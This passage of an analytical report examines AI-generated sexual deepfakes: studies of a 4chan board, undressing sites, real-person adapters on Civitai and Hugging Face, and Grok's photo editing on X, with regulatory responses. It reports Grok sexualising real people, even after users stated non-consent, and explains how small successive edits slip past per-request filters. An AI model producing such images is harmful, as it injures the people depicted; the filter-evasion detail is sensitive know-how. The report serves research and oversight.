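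A further classifier, built on Google's Gemini model, labelled each item by whether it showed a celebrity. Celebrities included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform. By that measure, 55.8% of the items showed people who weren't celebrities (60.3% of videos and 53.5% of images).

In their abstract, Cui and colleagues compare the 55.8% with "only 4.7% in prior studies" and conclude that abuse has shifted from public figures to people the users know. They cite no source for the 4.7%. The two earlier studies they discuss in most detail used sources where celebrities were bound to dominate. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) drew its main sample from models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied a site, closed since May 2025, whose rules allowed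 deepfakes only of celebrities.

Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often on that site and found that 95.3% were women, which leaves 4.7%. If the figure in the abstract comes from there, it is the share of targets who weren't women, not the share who weren't celebrities. They found that 271 people, or 14%, didn't meet the site's own definition of a celebrity, which required at least 100,000 followers on most platforms. The researchers could find no online presence for 29 of the 271.

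| Study | Where | Rule on targets | What it counted | Not celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Video site, late 2023 | Celebrities only | The 1,942 people shown most often | 14% |
| Cui and colleagues | 4chan board, early 2026 | None | 24,105 images and videos | 55.8% |
| Cui and colleagues | Same board | None | 16,876 requests | 74.8% |

Even 14% and 55.8% aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of people and the other a share of files, and the two studies used different thresholds for fame. The classifier was also right on 88 of 100 test images, so if all its errors were in the same direction, the true share on the board could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%.

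The mix of targets on the board is also biased, because it partly reflects the tastes of a handful of people. Cui and colleagues identified 61 regular makers who posted under a name. Six of the ten most active had opened threads with rules about whom they would accept as targets, and some ruled out celebrities.

Still, the claim is probably right that targeting has shifted toward private people. Three quarters of the requests concerned people who weren't celebrities, and requests show what users want more directly than a gallery does. A single photograph is also now enough to make an image. A reasonable estimate is that private people made up about half of the targets on this board in early 2026. The twelvefold rise that the abstract implies has no sound baseline, and some of the difference surely comes from comparing a site that barred private people with one that didn't.

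### Photographs that are mostly real

To separate AI images from real pornography, Cui and colleagues ran a commercial detector on every sexual image they had collected, and it flagged 13,539 as AI-generated. They then trained a second detector on undressed photographs and ran it on the images the first had passed as real. It found another 2,363, about 15% of the final set.

The first detector missed these inpainted photographs because only part of each had changed. When a detector classifies the whole image, most of what it evaluates is authentic.

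The count of 2,363 is uncertain. The second detector learned from 164 images and scored perfectly on 42 more, all from the same board. That is a small test for a tool that then had to find fakes among an unstated number of real photographs, where even a low false-positive rate could produce many errors. The count may also be too low, because the commercial detector probably caught some partly edited pictures and included them in the 13,539. For platforms, the important finding is that a general detector misses many of these edits, which is why researchers are building detectors for partial edits.

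### Images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to look for CSAM and have it removed, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. AI material remains a small share of everything its analysts handle. They label an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates it, so the true number may be higher.

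The Foundation attributes the growth to tools becoming more available and easier to use. In February 2026 it joined other child-protection organisations in asking governments to ban undressing tools everywhere, arguing that a service legal in one country reaches children in all of them. It also supports a UK bill's proposal to make it a crime to create or possess an image model designed to produce CSAM. It welcomed the UK government's decision to let approved bodies test AI models for this capability. Without such permission, a tester who showed that a model could produce CSAM might be committing an offence.

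### What precision added and what packaging added

Inpainting is precise because it leaves most of the photograph unchanged. Before it, making a recognisable picture of a particular person usually meant collecting images of them. Hawkins and colleagues found that people were training adapters on as few as 20 photographs, which are easy to find for an actress but harder to find for a neighbour. The same pattern appears on 4chan, where SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion for which users have shared many celebrity adapters, produced 36.4% of the fully generated images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people. Inpainting and the video models that animate a still picture need only one real photograph, so techniques like these widened the range of possible victims to almost anyone.

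However, users control hardly any of this precision. On undressing sites, the software decides what to change, so customers don't draw a mask and choose at most an outfit or a position. Greater realism may also add less harm than it seems to. Han and colleagues cite earlier research finding that viewers of sexual deepfakes often know they are fake, and that the harm to the person shown doesn't depend on how realistic they are. To humiliate someone, a picture needs to show a recognisable face, which even a crude face swap can do.

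The 4chan board roughly shows what packaging adds, because the tools there were free but few users had the skill to use them. They could download open models, and some threads linked to guides, but most people who wanted a picture asked somebody else to make it. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests in 41 days and could match only 22.6% of them to a result. The true rate is probably higher, because they matched mainly by comparing faces, which fails when a face is unclear. Even so, many requests evidently went unanswered. The 61 regular makers who posted under a name supplied about a fifth of all the material, and one of them posted 780 items.

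An undressing site removes that wait. It fulfills every request with no questions about the target, and it costs about 31 cents. Packaging probably explains more of the growth in the number of abusers than precision does. The face-swap apps support this view, since they offer no fine control and most still accept a nude. Stable Diffusion also had abusers from the start, but it was used against private people on a large scale only after others had built simpler tools around it. No study has separated the two effects. Researchers could do so by following the customers of a large site after it closes and counting how many move to another site, learn to run a model themselves, or stop.

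Packaging a model as a service also creates a weak point that a model on a private computer doesn't have. A business needs a web host, a payment processor and customers who can find it, and any of these can be taken away. An undressing site could run the same safety filters as OpenAI or Adobe, but they would block the images its customers pay for.

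## Model-hosting sites: Civitai and Hugging Face

An undressing site runs its own tool and sells the results, so one business is responsible for most of what happens. On a hosting site, that work is divided. One person trains an adapter on photographs of an actress, the site stores the file and shows it to visitors, and a stranger downloads it and decides what to make. The trainer can say that the adapter only reproduces a face, and the site can say that it only stores files. The stranger often generates the images on a private computer, where neither the trainer nor the site can see them.

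The two most discussed sites are Civitai, which specialises in image models and opened in November 2022, and Hugging Face, a much larger general library of AI models and datasets.

### Adapters of real people

To measure how much of this material anyone could download, Hawkins and colleagues listed every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, four in five of them adapters, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Only 2,804 people had uploaded them, so downloads averaged about 5,300 per uploader. Half of the uploaders had shared just one model, while one account had posted 975.

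Twenty photographs can be enough to train an adapter, though the makers of some popular ones used about 200. One video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from guides and model pages rather than training adapters themselves, so a typical adapter may take longer.

The "Celebrity" tag covered people few would call famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a group. Those 100 accounted for only about a tenth of all downloads, so removing models of the best-known people would have left most downloads unaffected.

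It is harder to tell how many of these models people used for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai's rules banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to tag models as sexual. The download figure doesn't measure sexual use either, because one copy can produce thousands of pictures or none, and some people surely wanted satire or fan art.

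The team compared the two hosts by searching each for variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, dropping the little-used ones, and reading the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349.

| Base model | Hugging Face: variants depicting a real person | Civitai: variants depicting a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| FLUX | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

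About 96% of the real people depicted were women. Part of the gap between the sites comes from sampling, because the Civitai sample contained only adapters and the Hugging Face sample also included other kinds of model. But the FLUX figures are high on both sites, and 44.3% of FLUX adapters on Civitai depicted a real person by December 2024.

Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them, so an adapter could stay up as long as its sample images were modest. The site was stricter about children. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no adapter there designed to produce photorealistic minors. A host can evidently screen out models it considers unacceptable.

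### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, published by 404 Media that July, attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, which didn't want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. Hawkins and colleagues counted about $1,500 in total tips to the makers of celebrity models, so the site had little money at stake in the models themselves, but losing card payments would have hurt the whole business.

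Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. That fits the earlier count, since users were uploading nearly 2,400 a month at the end of 2024 and had five more months to add to the total.

Civitai had given the original uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and other users copied the models to Hugging Face during that time. 404 Media checked the Zurich list of deleted models against the copies and found copies of more than 5,000 of them, or about one in ten. The true share was probably higher, because hundreds of people were still finding and re-uploading models when the article appeared.

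Many of the copies had generic names, so a visitor to Hugging Face couldn't tell from the page whom a model depicted. Moderators who rely on names, or on complaints from the people depicted, would have the same trouble. But the Zurich list also included each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, which stays the same when the file is renamed. Hugging Face could have caught exact copies by comparing uploads with that list.

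Nobody has published how many people used the archived copies, so it is unclear whether the ban reduced abuse or only moved it elsewhere. People who had already downloaded an adapter still had it. Those who used to search Civitai for a person's name now had to know that an archive existed and how to search it, which probably put off many casual users. The ban very likely reduced the number of people who came across such models while doing little to stop those already committed to using them.

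Hugging Face's rules should have covered at least some of the copies. Its policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent. Hawkins and colleagues also quote a clause against publishing content without the consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly every adapter of a real person. Some months later, 404 Media read the policy and found nothing that explicitly forbade models of real people. Either the wording had changed or the two read it differently, and an uploader would have had the same difficulty telling whether such models were allowed.

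A week after that article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up. Transformer's journalists also found a model aimed at sexual images of an actress with a teenage-looking likeness, which clearly broke the rules. It had been on the site for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so displacement can't explain it. Hugging Face asked people to report such material. After the journalists sent links, the company removed some of the models, left others up, and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders.

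Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the site still hosted tools intended for making fake nudes of senior political figures from both US parties.

### Tools that run on the host's own servers

Hugging Face also runs models for people through Spaces, small web apps that anyone can publish and others can use free in a browser. Running a downloaded adapter takes a suitable computer and some skill, but someone using a Space only has to upload a photograph and type a sentence.

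When someone uses a Space that runs on Hugging Face's servers, the photograph, the instruction and the result can all pass through those servers, much as they would at OpenAI or Adobe. Whether anyone checks them depends on the Space's author, who may be a hobbyist demonstrating a model someone else trained.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how often Space authors add a check. They work for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and used the language model GLM-5.2 to read the source code of those that output images or video.

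The sample contained nearly 500 Hugging Face Spaces, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). About 3% of them, or roughly 15 apps, showed a check on the finished image, and most of those used the free safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. None checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph.

Some Spaces may pass requests to an outside company's model, which could apply filters that can't be found by reading the Space's code. The language model may also have misread some programs. Neither problem is likely to change the findings much, because a second test covered what the tools would do.

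For that test, the auditors used the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plainly worded request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied, and one success is enough to show that a model can do this. The other two results are weaker evidence of safety, since the auditors made only one request of each model.

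WIRED adds that most of these apps were advertised as general image editors and none was described as an undressing tool. As with the face-swap apps, a host that searched app descriptions for such tools would miss them. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse requests to undress people.

### What people asked for

The auditors also published image-editing Spaces of their own to learn how people used such tools. These Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In one week the auditors collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, which they sorted with Gemma 4, an open Google model that reads images and text. The counts below are rounded and calculated from the percentages that Bouchaud and Semenzin report.

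| Requests | Reported share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Sexual, and aimed at undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the upload | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual, and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people users sought to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests concerned a well-known person, whereas most of the popular adapters on Civitai depicted actresses and musicians. This difference is consistent with how the tools work, since an image editor needs only one photograph of a person.

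The 73% figure has already been widely repeated, and it is easy to overinterpret. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound on the explicit requests that such Spaces handle, because they hadn't marketed theirs as sexual. That is reasonable for Spaces that openly offer undressing, but it doesn't hold for Hugging Face as a whole and may not hold even for its popular image editors.

Visitors to the auditors' Spaces were probably much more likely to want sexual images than the average user of an image editor. People have little reason to try an unknown demo for edits that a phone or well-known chatbot can do, such as removing a background, but they have a very good reason to try one after ChatGPT refuses their request.

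If many of them did come after a refusal elsewhere, the figure would be rare evidence that risk had moved from one service to another. The auditors can't tell, because they deliberately stored no accounts or addresses. This protected users, but it also means nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 requests. The error message may also have inflated the sexual share. A determined user might rephrase a failed request several times, and removing duplicates wouldn't catch the variations, while someone with a holiday photo would probably leave.

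The auditors checked a subset of Gemma's labels by hand but published no error rate. A small error rate would barely change the 73% figure, but a few dozen mistakes among the nearly 800 sexual requests could halve or double the count of about 53 involving minors. Such mistakes are plausible because a model's guess at age from a photograph is unreliable around 18. Some requests unmistakably involved minors, however, so the uncertainty is about how many there were.

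Bouchaud and Semenzin also acknowledge that it is unclear how many of the photographs showed real people. AI-generated pictures are common, so some users were surely editing invented characters. The 3.6% doesn't help, because a model can only recognise well-known people. If half of the uploads showed real people, which is an arbitrary assumption, users would have made about 330 requests in a week to sexualise a real person, at a few obscure demos that produced nothing. Even this rough estimate supports the auditors' main point that people use general editors on Hugging Face for abuse. It can't be scaled up to the whole site, because nobody outside the company knows how much traffic the other Spaces receive.

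### What Hugging Face could check

The auditors shared their findings with Hugging Face before publication. When WIRED first ran the story on 28 July 2026, the company hadn't answered its questions about moderation, although some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after the magazine contacted the company. Hugging Face later replied to WIRED, and the Joint Economic Committee letter summarises the reply. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on it, but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

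Bouchaud told WIRED the opposite, that the company could easily filter what goes in and out. Both have a point. Hugging Face had 1.5 million Spaces as of July 2026, each a program written by its own author. They may take text, sound, medical scans or game moves, so a single filter for all of them would be very hard to build. But the abuse comes from image editors, which Hugging Face already groups into a category and ranks. The auditors found the problem by looking at the top of that ranking. The company could require image editors on its servers to check finished images with a free tool that a few authors have already installed.

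Testing the tools would avoid reading users' photographs. In a 5 August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests a Space and flags the app if it can produce NCII. AI Forensics ran it on Hugging Face and says it found such apps, which the organisation takes as proof that automatic detection is feasible.

This answers part of the company's objection, since a host can test an app without intercepting anyone's requests. How useful the test would be depends on how many harmful apps it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Authors can change a Space at any time, so the host would have to repeat the test. Testing would not affect adapters that people download and run at home.

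On 30 July Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and asked for a reply by 20 August. She asked what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether the company had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs, and what had prevented it from doing so. Finally, she asked what the host, the Space's author, the model's developer and any outside service should each do to prevent misuse.

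Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content. Stan relays a concern that the EU's ban on undressing apps will miss tools like these because they are upstream of the apps. How far the law applies to hosts is a separate question.

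The most recent evidence on how Hugging Face enforces its rules concerns language models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that the site had held more than 6,500 language models in July whose makers advertised them as having no safeguards. In early October the company took down one that its maker had explicitly labelled for cyberattacks. It left up others with similar marketing, some by the same author, and didn't explain the difference. The case doesn't show how the company treats image editors, but in 2025 it was similarly inconsistent with celebrity adapters, removing some and leaving others from the same accounts. Stokel-Walker thinks the question of enforcement has become more pressing since Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, bought Hugging Face.

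## Grok's image editing on X

When people abuse an app on Hugging Face, the company can blame the outside developer who wrote it. X had no outside developer to blame when its chatbot, Grok, began editing photographs to make people appear undressed, because Elon Musk's companies built and ran the model and owned the platform where its pictures appeared. SpaceX now owns all of it.

xAI, Musk's AI company, introduced Grok in 2023, and X built it into the site in December 2024. Anyone can mention Grok under a post and get an answer in the same public thread. Most people use it to look things up, check facts or win arguments. In December 2025 X extended it to photographs. A user typed the change they wanted, and Grok posted the edited picture as its reply. This is instruction-based editing in its plainest form, with no mask or skeleton, so users had less precise control than with most of the tools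 described so far.

Grok's image editing made it more convenient to create and publish sexual images of real people. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone who wanted such an image used to have to find a capable tool, get a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already there, and Grok published the edited image in its reply. Undressing sites charge a fee and let the customer decide whether to share the result, whereas Grok made the image for free and, if a woman had posted the photograph herself, published it where her own followers could see it.

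### From rollout to restrictions

X gave users the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People could use it to undress someone in a real photograph, put them in a bikini or place them in a sexual position, and very many did. At the start of January, X's Safety account responded by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the warning. The feature stayed open to everybody for several more days.

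On 9 January X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. A subscription ties each request to a payment, which should deter some people, but the tool still did the same things for those who paid. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents by the researcher Lefkowitz, who argued that X had started earning money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

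Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). On 12 January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation two days later.

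That same day, 14 January, X added technical restrictions meant to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. This was the first of X's measures to change what Grok would draw. According to The Mendocino Voice, the company also blocked pictures of people in bikinis in places where generating them is illegal. Bonta gave xAI credit for these steps but said their effect was unclear. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Ofcom called them a "welcome development" and kept its case open.

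### Counting the January images

The New York Times (2026) reviewed nine days of Grok's posts and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. These figures imply a total of about 4.4 million image posts, or nearly half a million a day.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, that Grok made 3,002,712 sexualised images in 11 days. CCDH used AI-assisted analysis to sort a sample of 20,000 images, counted 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in that time. The 11 days ran from 29 December to 8 January, the day before the feature was limited to subscribers, so the estimate covers a period when it was free.

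The two counts are closer than 41% and 65% suggest, because CCDH also included men and children. Its figure for women only was almost two million, roughly 43% of its total.

CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts to one every 41 seconds. Each sampled image represents about 230 on X, so that estimate must rest on roughly 100 sampled images. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the analysis judged every age correctly, which is unlikely for older teenagers. Sampling error for the three million total is only about 30,000 either way, so its accuracy depends much more on which images the analysis counted as sexualised.

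Neither number is a count of NCII, because a finished picture doesn't show whether the person in it was real or had asked for the edit. The 23,000 isn't a legal count of CSAM either, although others have repeated it as one. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), for example, refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. CCDH's category is sexualised images of people who are likely to be children, and its figure is a central estimate that could be too high or too low. The Internet Watch Foundation's figures, by contrast, come from analysts who assessed each item.

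The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied produced about 590 abusive items a day, while CCDH's estimate for X works out at about 273,000 a day. Even if only one in a hundred of those would have met the 4chan study's stricter standard, X still produced more than four times as much as the board.

### What testers found after 14 January

The first gap testers reported was in the standalone Grok app, which reportedly still undressed real people in photographs after X had restricted Grok on its own site. Engadget noted this when CCDH published its estimate.

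Reuters journalists later found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people when the user stated that the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is a worse failure than missing a disguised request, because the user had stated the lack of consent in the prompt, which a photograph can't show.

On 17 February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of regulatory decisions. Ofcom's researchers would test the services during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Ofcom's October update on the case gave no results from the audit.

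The most detailed public measurement covers nearly the same weeks, from 19 February to 27 March 2026. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a way to study platform risks, but X declined. They instead set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times each day and saved the newest twenty or so conversations. The researchers acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

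| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Collected | 2,039,067 |
| Grok generated an image | 51,477 |
| Images still available for analysis | 50,041 |
| Flagged by an AI model as a request for NCII that Grok fulfilled | 2,643 |
| Confirmed by a human annotator | 1,526 (3.05% of those analysed) |
| Confirmed, and about someone other than the user | 1,469 (2.94%) |

The AI model was Qwen3.5, an open model that reads text and images. It compared the picture before and after the edit and looked for an explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person and a result that complied. A single annotator then checked everything it had flagged, so that as few people as possible were exposed to the material. The estimate is a range because in 57 cases users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

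The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 3%. In a test on 200 conversations, half of which the model had labeled harmless, it caught 98.5% of the abusive requests, or about one miss among the 100 it had labeled harmless. If one in a hundred of the roughly 47,000 conversations it labeled harmless in the full set were also abusive, there would be around 470 more cases, and the rate would be 4%. One miss is far too few for a reliable estimate, but a model can score well on a balanced test and still miss a sizeable share of cases when abuse is rare. The model also looked for explicit requests, so it would tend to miss abusive requests worded innocently.

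The 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared could also add to the total, since users or moderators may have deleted the worst images. Even if all of these conversations were abusive, the rate would be below 6%.

Abuse appeared throughout the five weeks. Its share was in the low single digits on most days, above 4% on several, and slightly above 6% on one. This does not look like a brief lapse that X then fixed.

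### What users asked for

Fontana and colleagues sorted the 1,526 conversations by the kind of change requested. A language model proposed the categories from written summaries, then scored each conversation against them. A conversation can fall under several categories, so the shares add up to far more than 100%.

| Kind of change | Share of confirmed conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
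| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothing or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| Swapping in a specific costume | 28.4% |
| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% |
| Pose or viewing angle | 20.2% |
| Material or transparency of clothing | 14.7% |
| Enlarging a body part | 10.3% |
| Cut or structure of a garment | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| Facial features or expression | 5.1% |

Fewer than half of the conversations involved taking clothes off. A safety filter that checks only for nudity in the finished image would therefore miss much of this material, and a stricter filter would also block legitimate pictures, such as those a swimwear shop posts. The image is abusive because of how it differs from the photograph the user started from.

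One request in five changed the pose or camera angle. Grok's users did this with a phrase instead of the skeleton that ControlNet uses, which gave them less exact control but evidently enough for their purpose. Costume swaps are closer to precise control because the user typically supplies a second picture showing the outfit, so the wording of the request can be quite bland.

### Why small edits get past a check on each request

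Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter scores how far an edit sexualises the person in a picture, from 0 to 1, and blocks anything above 0.5. A user asks for three modest changes in a row, and all three pass because each scores 0.25 against the previous picture. The final picture scores about 0.75 against the original photograph, so the filter would have blocked it if the user had asked for all the changes at once. The filter judged each request correctly on its own, but it should have compared each picture with the original instead of the previous one.

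This is why Fontana and colleagues want checks on whole conversations. Before Grok posts anything, a check would examine the post it is replying to, the user's request, any attached pictures and the result together, to determine whether the edit sexualises a real person. In the example, the check would keep the first photograph and score every later version against it. X could do this more easily than most providers because the whole thread is already on its servers.

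The researchers argue that users worked in small steps, but their evidence for this is limited. Three quarters of the confirmed conversations involved two or more kinds of change, but a single message can ask for several changes at once. The data for each conversation include some context, one request and Grok's reply, and the researchers don't report how many rounds of editing came before. Some of their examples are clearly follow-ups, such as a user who complains about the previous result and asks for another, but it is unknown how common these were. Their other claim, that a check has to consider the photograph and the request together, is better supported.

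Checks on conversations would also block some legitimate edits. People edit their own holiday pictures, and costume designers and clothes shops have good reasons to change what a model is wearing. X would have to decide how many of these users to refuse in order to stop misuse. Fontana and colleagues don't estimate that number, which would largely determine whether a platform could accept the check.

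### Targets

Most of the confirmed conversations (85.9%) sexualised a single person, and 80.9% of the people depicted appeared to be women. The model labelled 25.1% of them content creators, 23.9% celebrities and 22.7% private individuals, with the rest in smaller groups.

Those roles deserve little confidence, because the model matched human judgement only 52% of the time and the human annotators often disagreed among themselves. Fontana and colleagues regard the share of private individuals as conservative, since some people in other groups may also be private. But the model could also mistake a content creator with a modest following for a private person, which would inflate that share.

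The figure differs from the pattern on the 4chan board and on Hugging Face, where most requests concerned people who weren't famous. On X the photograph usually comes from the site itself, where users mostly see posts by people with an audience, so the choice of victims seems to depend on which pictures are available.

### Why the January and spring figures can't be compared

CCDH's 65% and the 3% that Fontana and colleagues found measure different things, so comparing them does not show that X's restrictions removed 95% of the abuse.

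| | The New York Times | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days, early January | 11 days from 29 December | 19 February to 27 March |
| Who could make images | Everyone | Everyone | Paying subscribers, under the 14 January restrictions |
| What they counted | Grok's image posts | Images Grok made | Public conversations with an image |
| What qualified | Sexualised imagery of women | Sexualised imagery of anyone | An explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
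| Share | 41% | 65% | About 3% |

A picture of an invented woman in a bikini could count towards the 65% but not the 3%. Grok may have made many such pictures in the spring, but nobody has sorted the spring images by CCDH's definition. The denominator had also changed. If the limit to subscribers drove away casual users of every kind, the abusive share could have stayed the same while the number of abusive images fell sharply. Fontana and colleagues say they have no comparable data from before the restrictions and can't tell whether the rate rose, fell or held steady.

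The absolute number in the spring is equally uncertain, because the researchers don't know what fraction of Grok's conversations they captured. If Grok had kept making images at January's pace, 3% would have meant nearly 15,000 cases a day, but it almost certainly made fewer because only subscribers could use it.

Abuse in public threads very likely fell sharply after 14 January. Sexualised pictures made up a large part of Grok's output in early January, but by the spring clear cases of abuse were a small minority. Differences in definition probably can't explain the whole drop. The study doesn't show where the people behind the earlier images went, because it didn't cover private use of Grok, and testers had found the restrictions missing in the standalone app. X could use its own logs to establish both whether abuse fell and where those users went.

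### Where X placed the blame

X's January warning compared prompting Grok with uploading an illegal file. The user's intent may be the same in both cases, but X only hosts an uploaded picture, whereas its own model makes the picture when a user prompts Grok, and its own account posts it. By then the company has received the photograph, the instruction and the identity of the account that asked. The warning also covered only illegal content, and a fake picture of an adult in a bikini is illegal in some countries but not in others.

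The spring data gives some idea of how much abuse X could have prevented by punishing users. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 accounts. The 170 accounts that appeared more than once produced 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active produced 20.3%. If X had suspended each of the 170 after its first case, and none had come back under a new name, about 690 cases, or 45%, would not have happened. The real share would be higher, since some accounts that appear only once made other such requests that the sample missed. X doesn't seem to have punished users much, since the nine most active accounts each produced about 34 public cases. But a large part of the abuse came from people with no earlier case in the data, and only a refusal by Grok would have stopped them.

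The people in the pictures couldn't rely on X's reporting system either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported intimate images on X through its channel for nonconsensual nudity. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported as copyright violations.

The company's position changed little over the year. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, it said it condemned such content and would pursue bad actors, according to Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026).

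### How regulators answered

Regulators have concentrated on the product and the companies' own decisions. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) described the creation of these images as a matter of xAI's business practices and demanded that the company stop at once. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) reports that Dan Rayfield, the state's attorney general, accused SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place". Both states point to Grok's "spicy mode", which the companies advertised. Virginia alleges that they removed industry-standard safeguards to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of new users.

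In Europe, the dispute is about whether X considered the danger at all. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok. X apparently didn't treat Grok as part of the service it had to assess. She argues that it should have, because each of the three variants of Grok is either part of X or a related system. One report rated the risk of CSAM spreading on X as low. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

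The empty risk report makes it harder for X to present the January images as purely the work of its users, because a company that had never considered how people might misuse the feature was not prepared to prevent that misuse. It doesn't prove that a fuller report would have changed the launch.

### Where the cases stand

| Authority or claimant | Against | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
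| Ofcom | X | Open since 12 January; no findings yet |
| European Commission | X | Open since early 2026; undecided |
| California attorney general | xAI | Cease-and-desist letter on 16 January; no announced outcome |
| Lawyers for victims who are minors | xAI | Class action filed in March |
| Virginia and Oregon | SpaceX, X Corp. and others | Lawsuits filed on 23 November |

Ofcom's case has narrowed. On 3 February it concluded that a gap in British law put xAI outside its jurisdiction, which left X as its only target. The investigation therefore does not reach users who moved from X's threads to the standalone Grok app. In October Ofcom set aside the duties that concern children's access to harmful content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes open pornography on X, but this fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. The case now focuses on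 whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision. A fine could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year.

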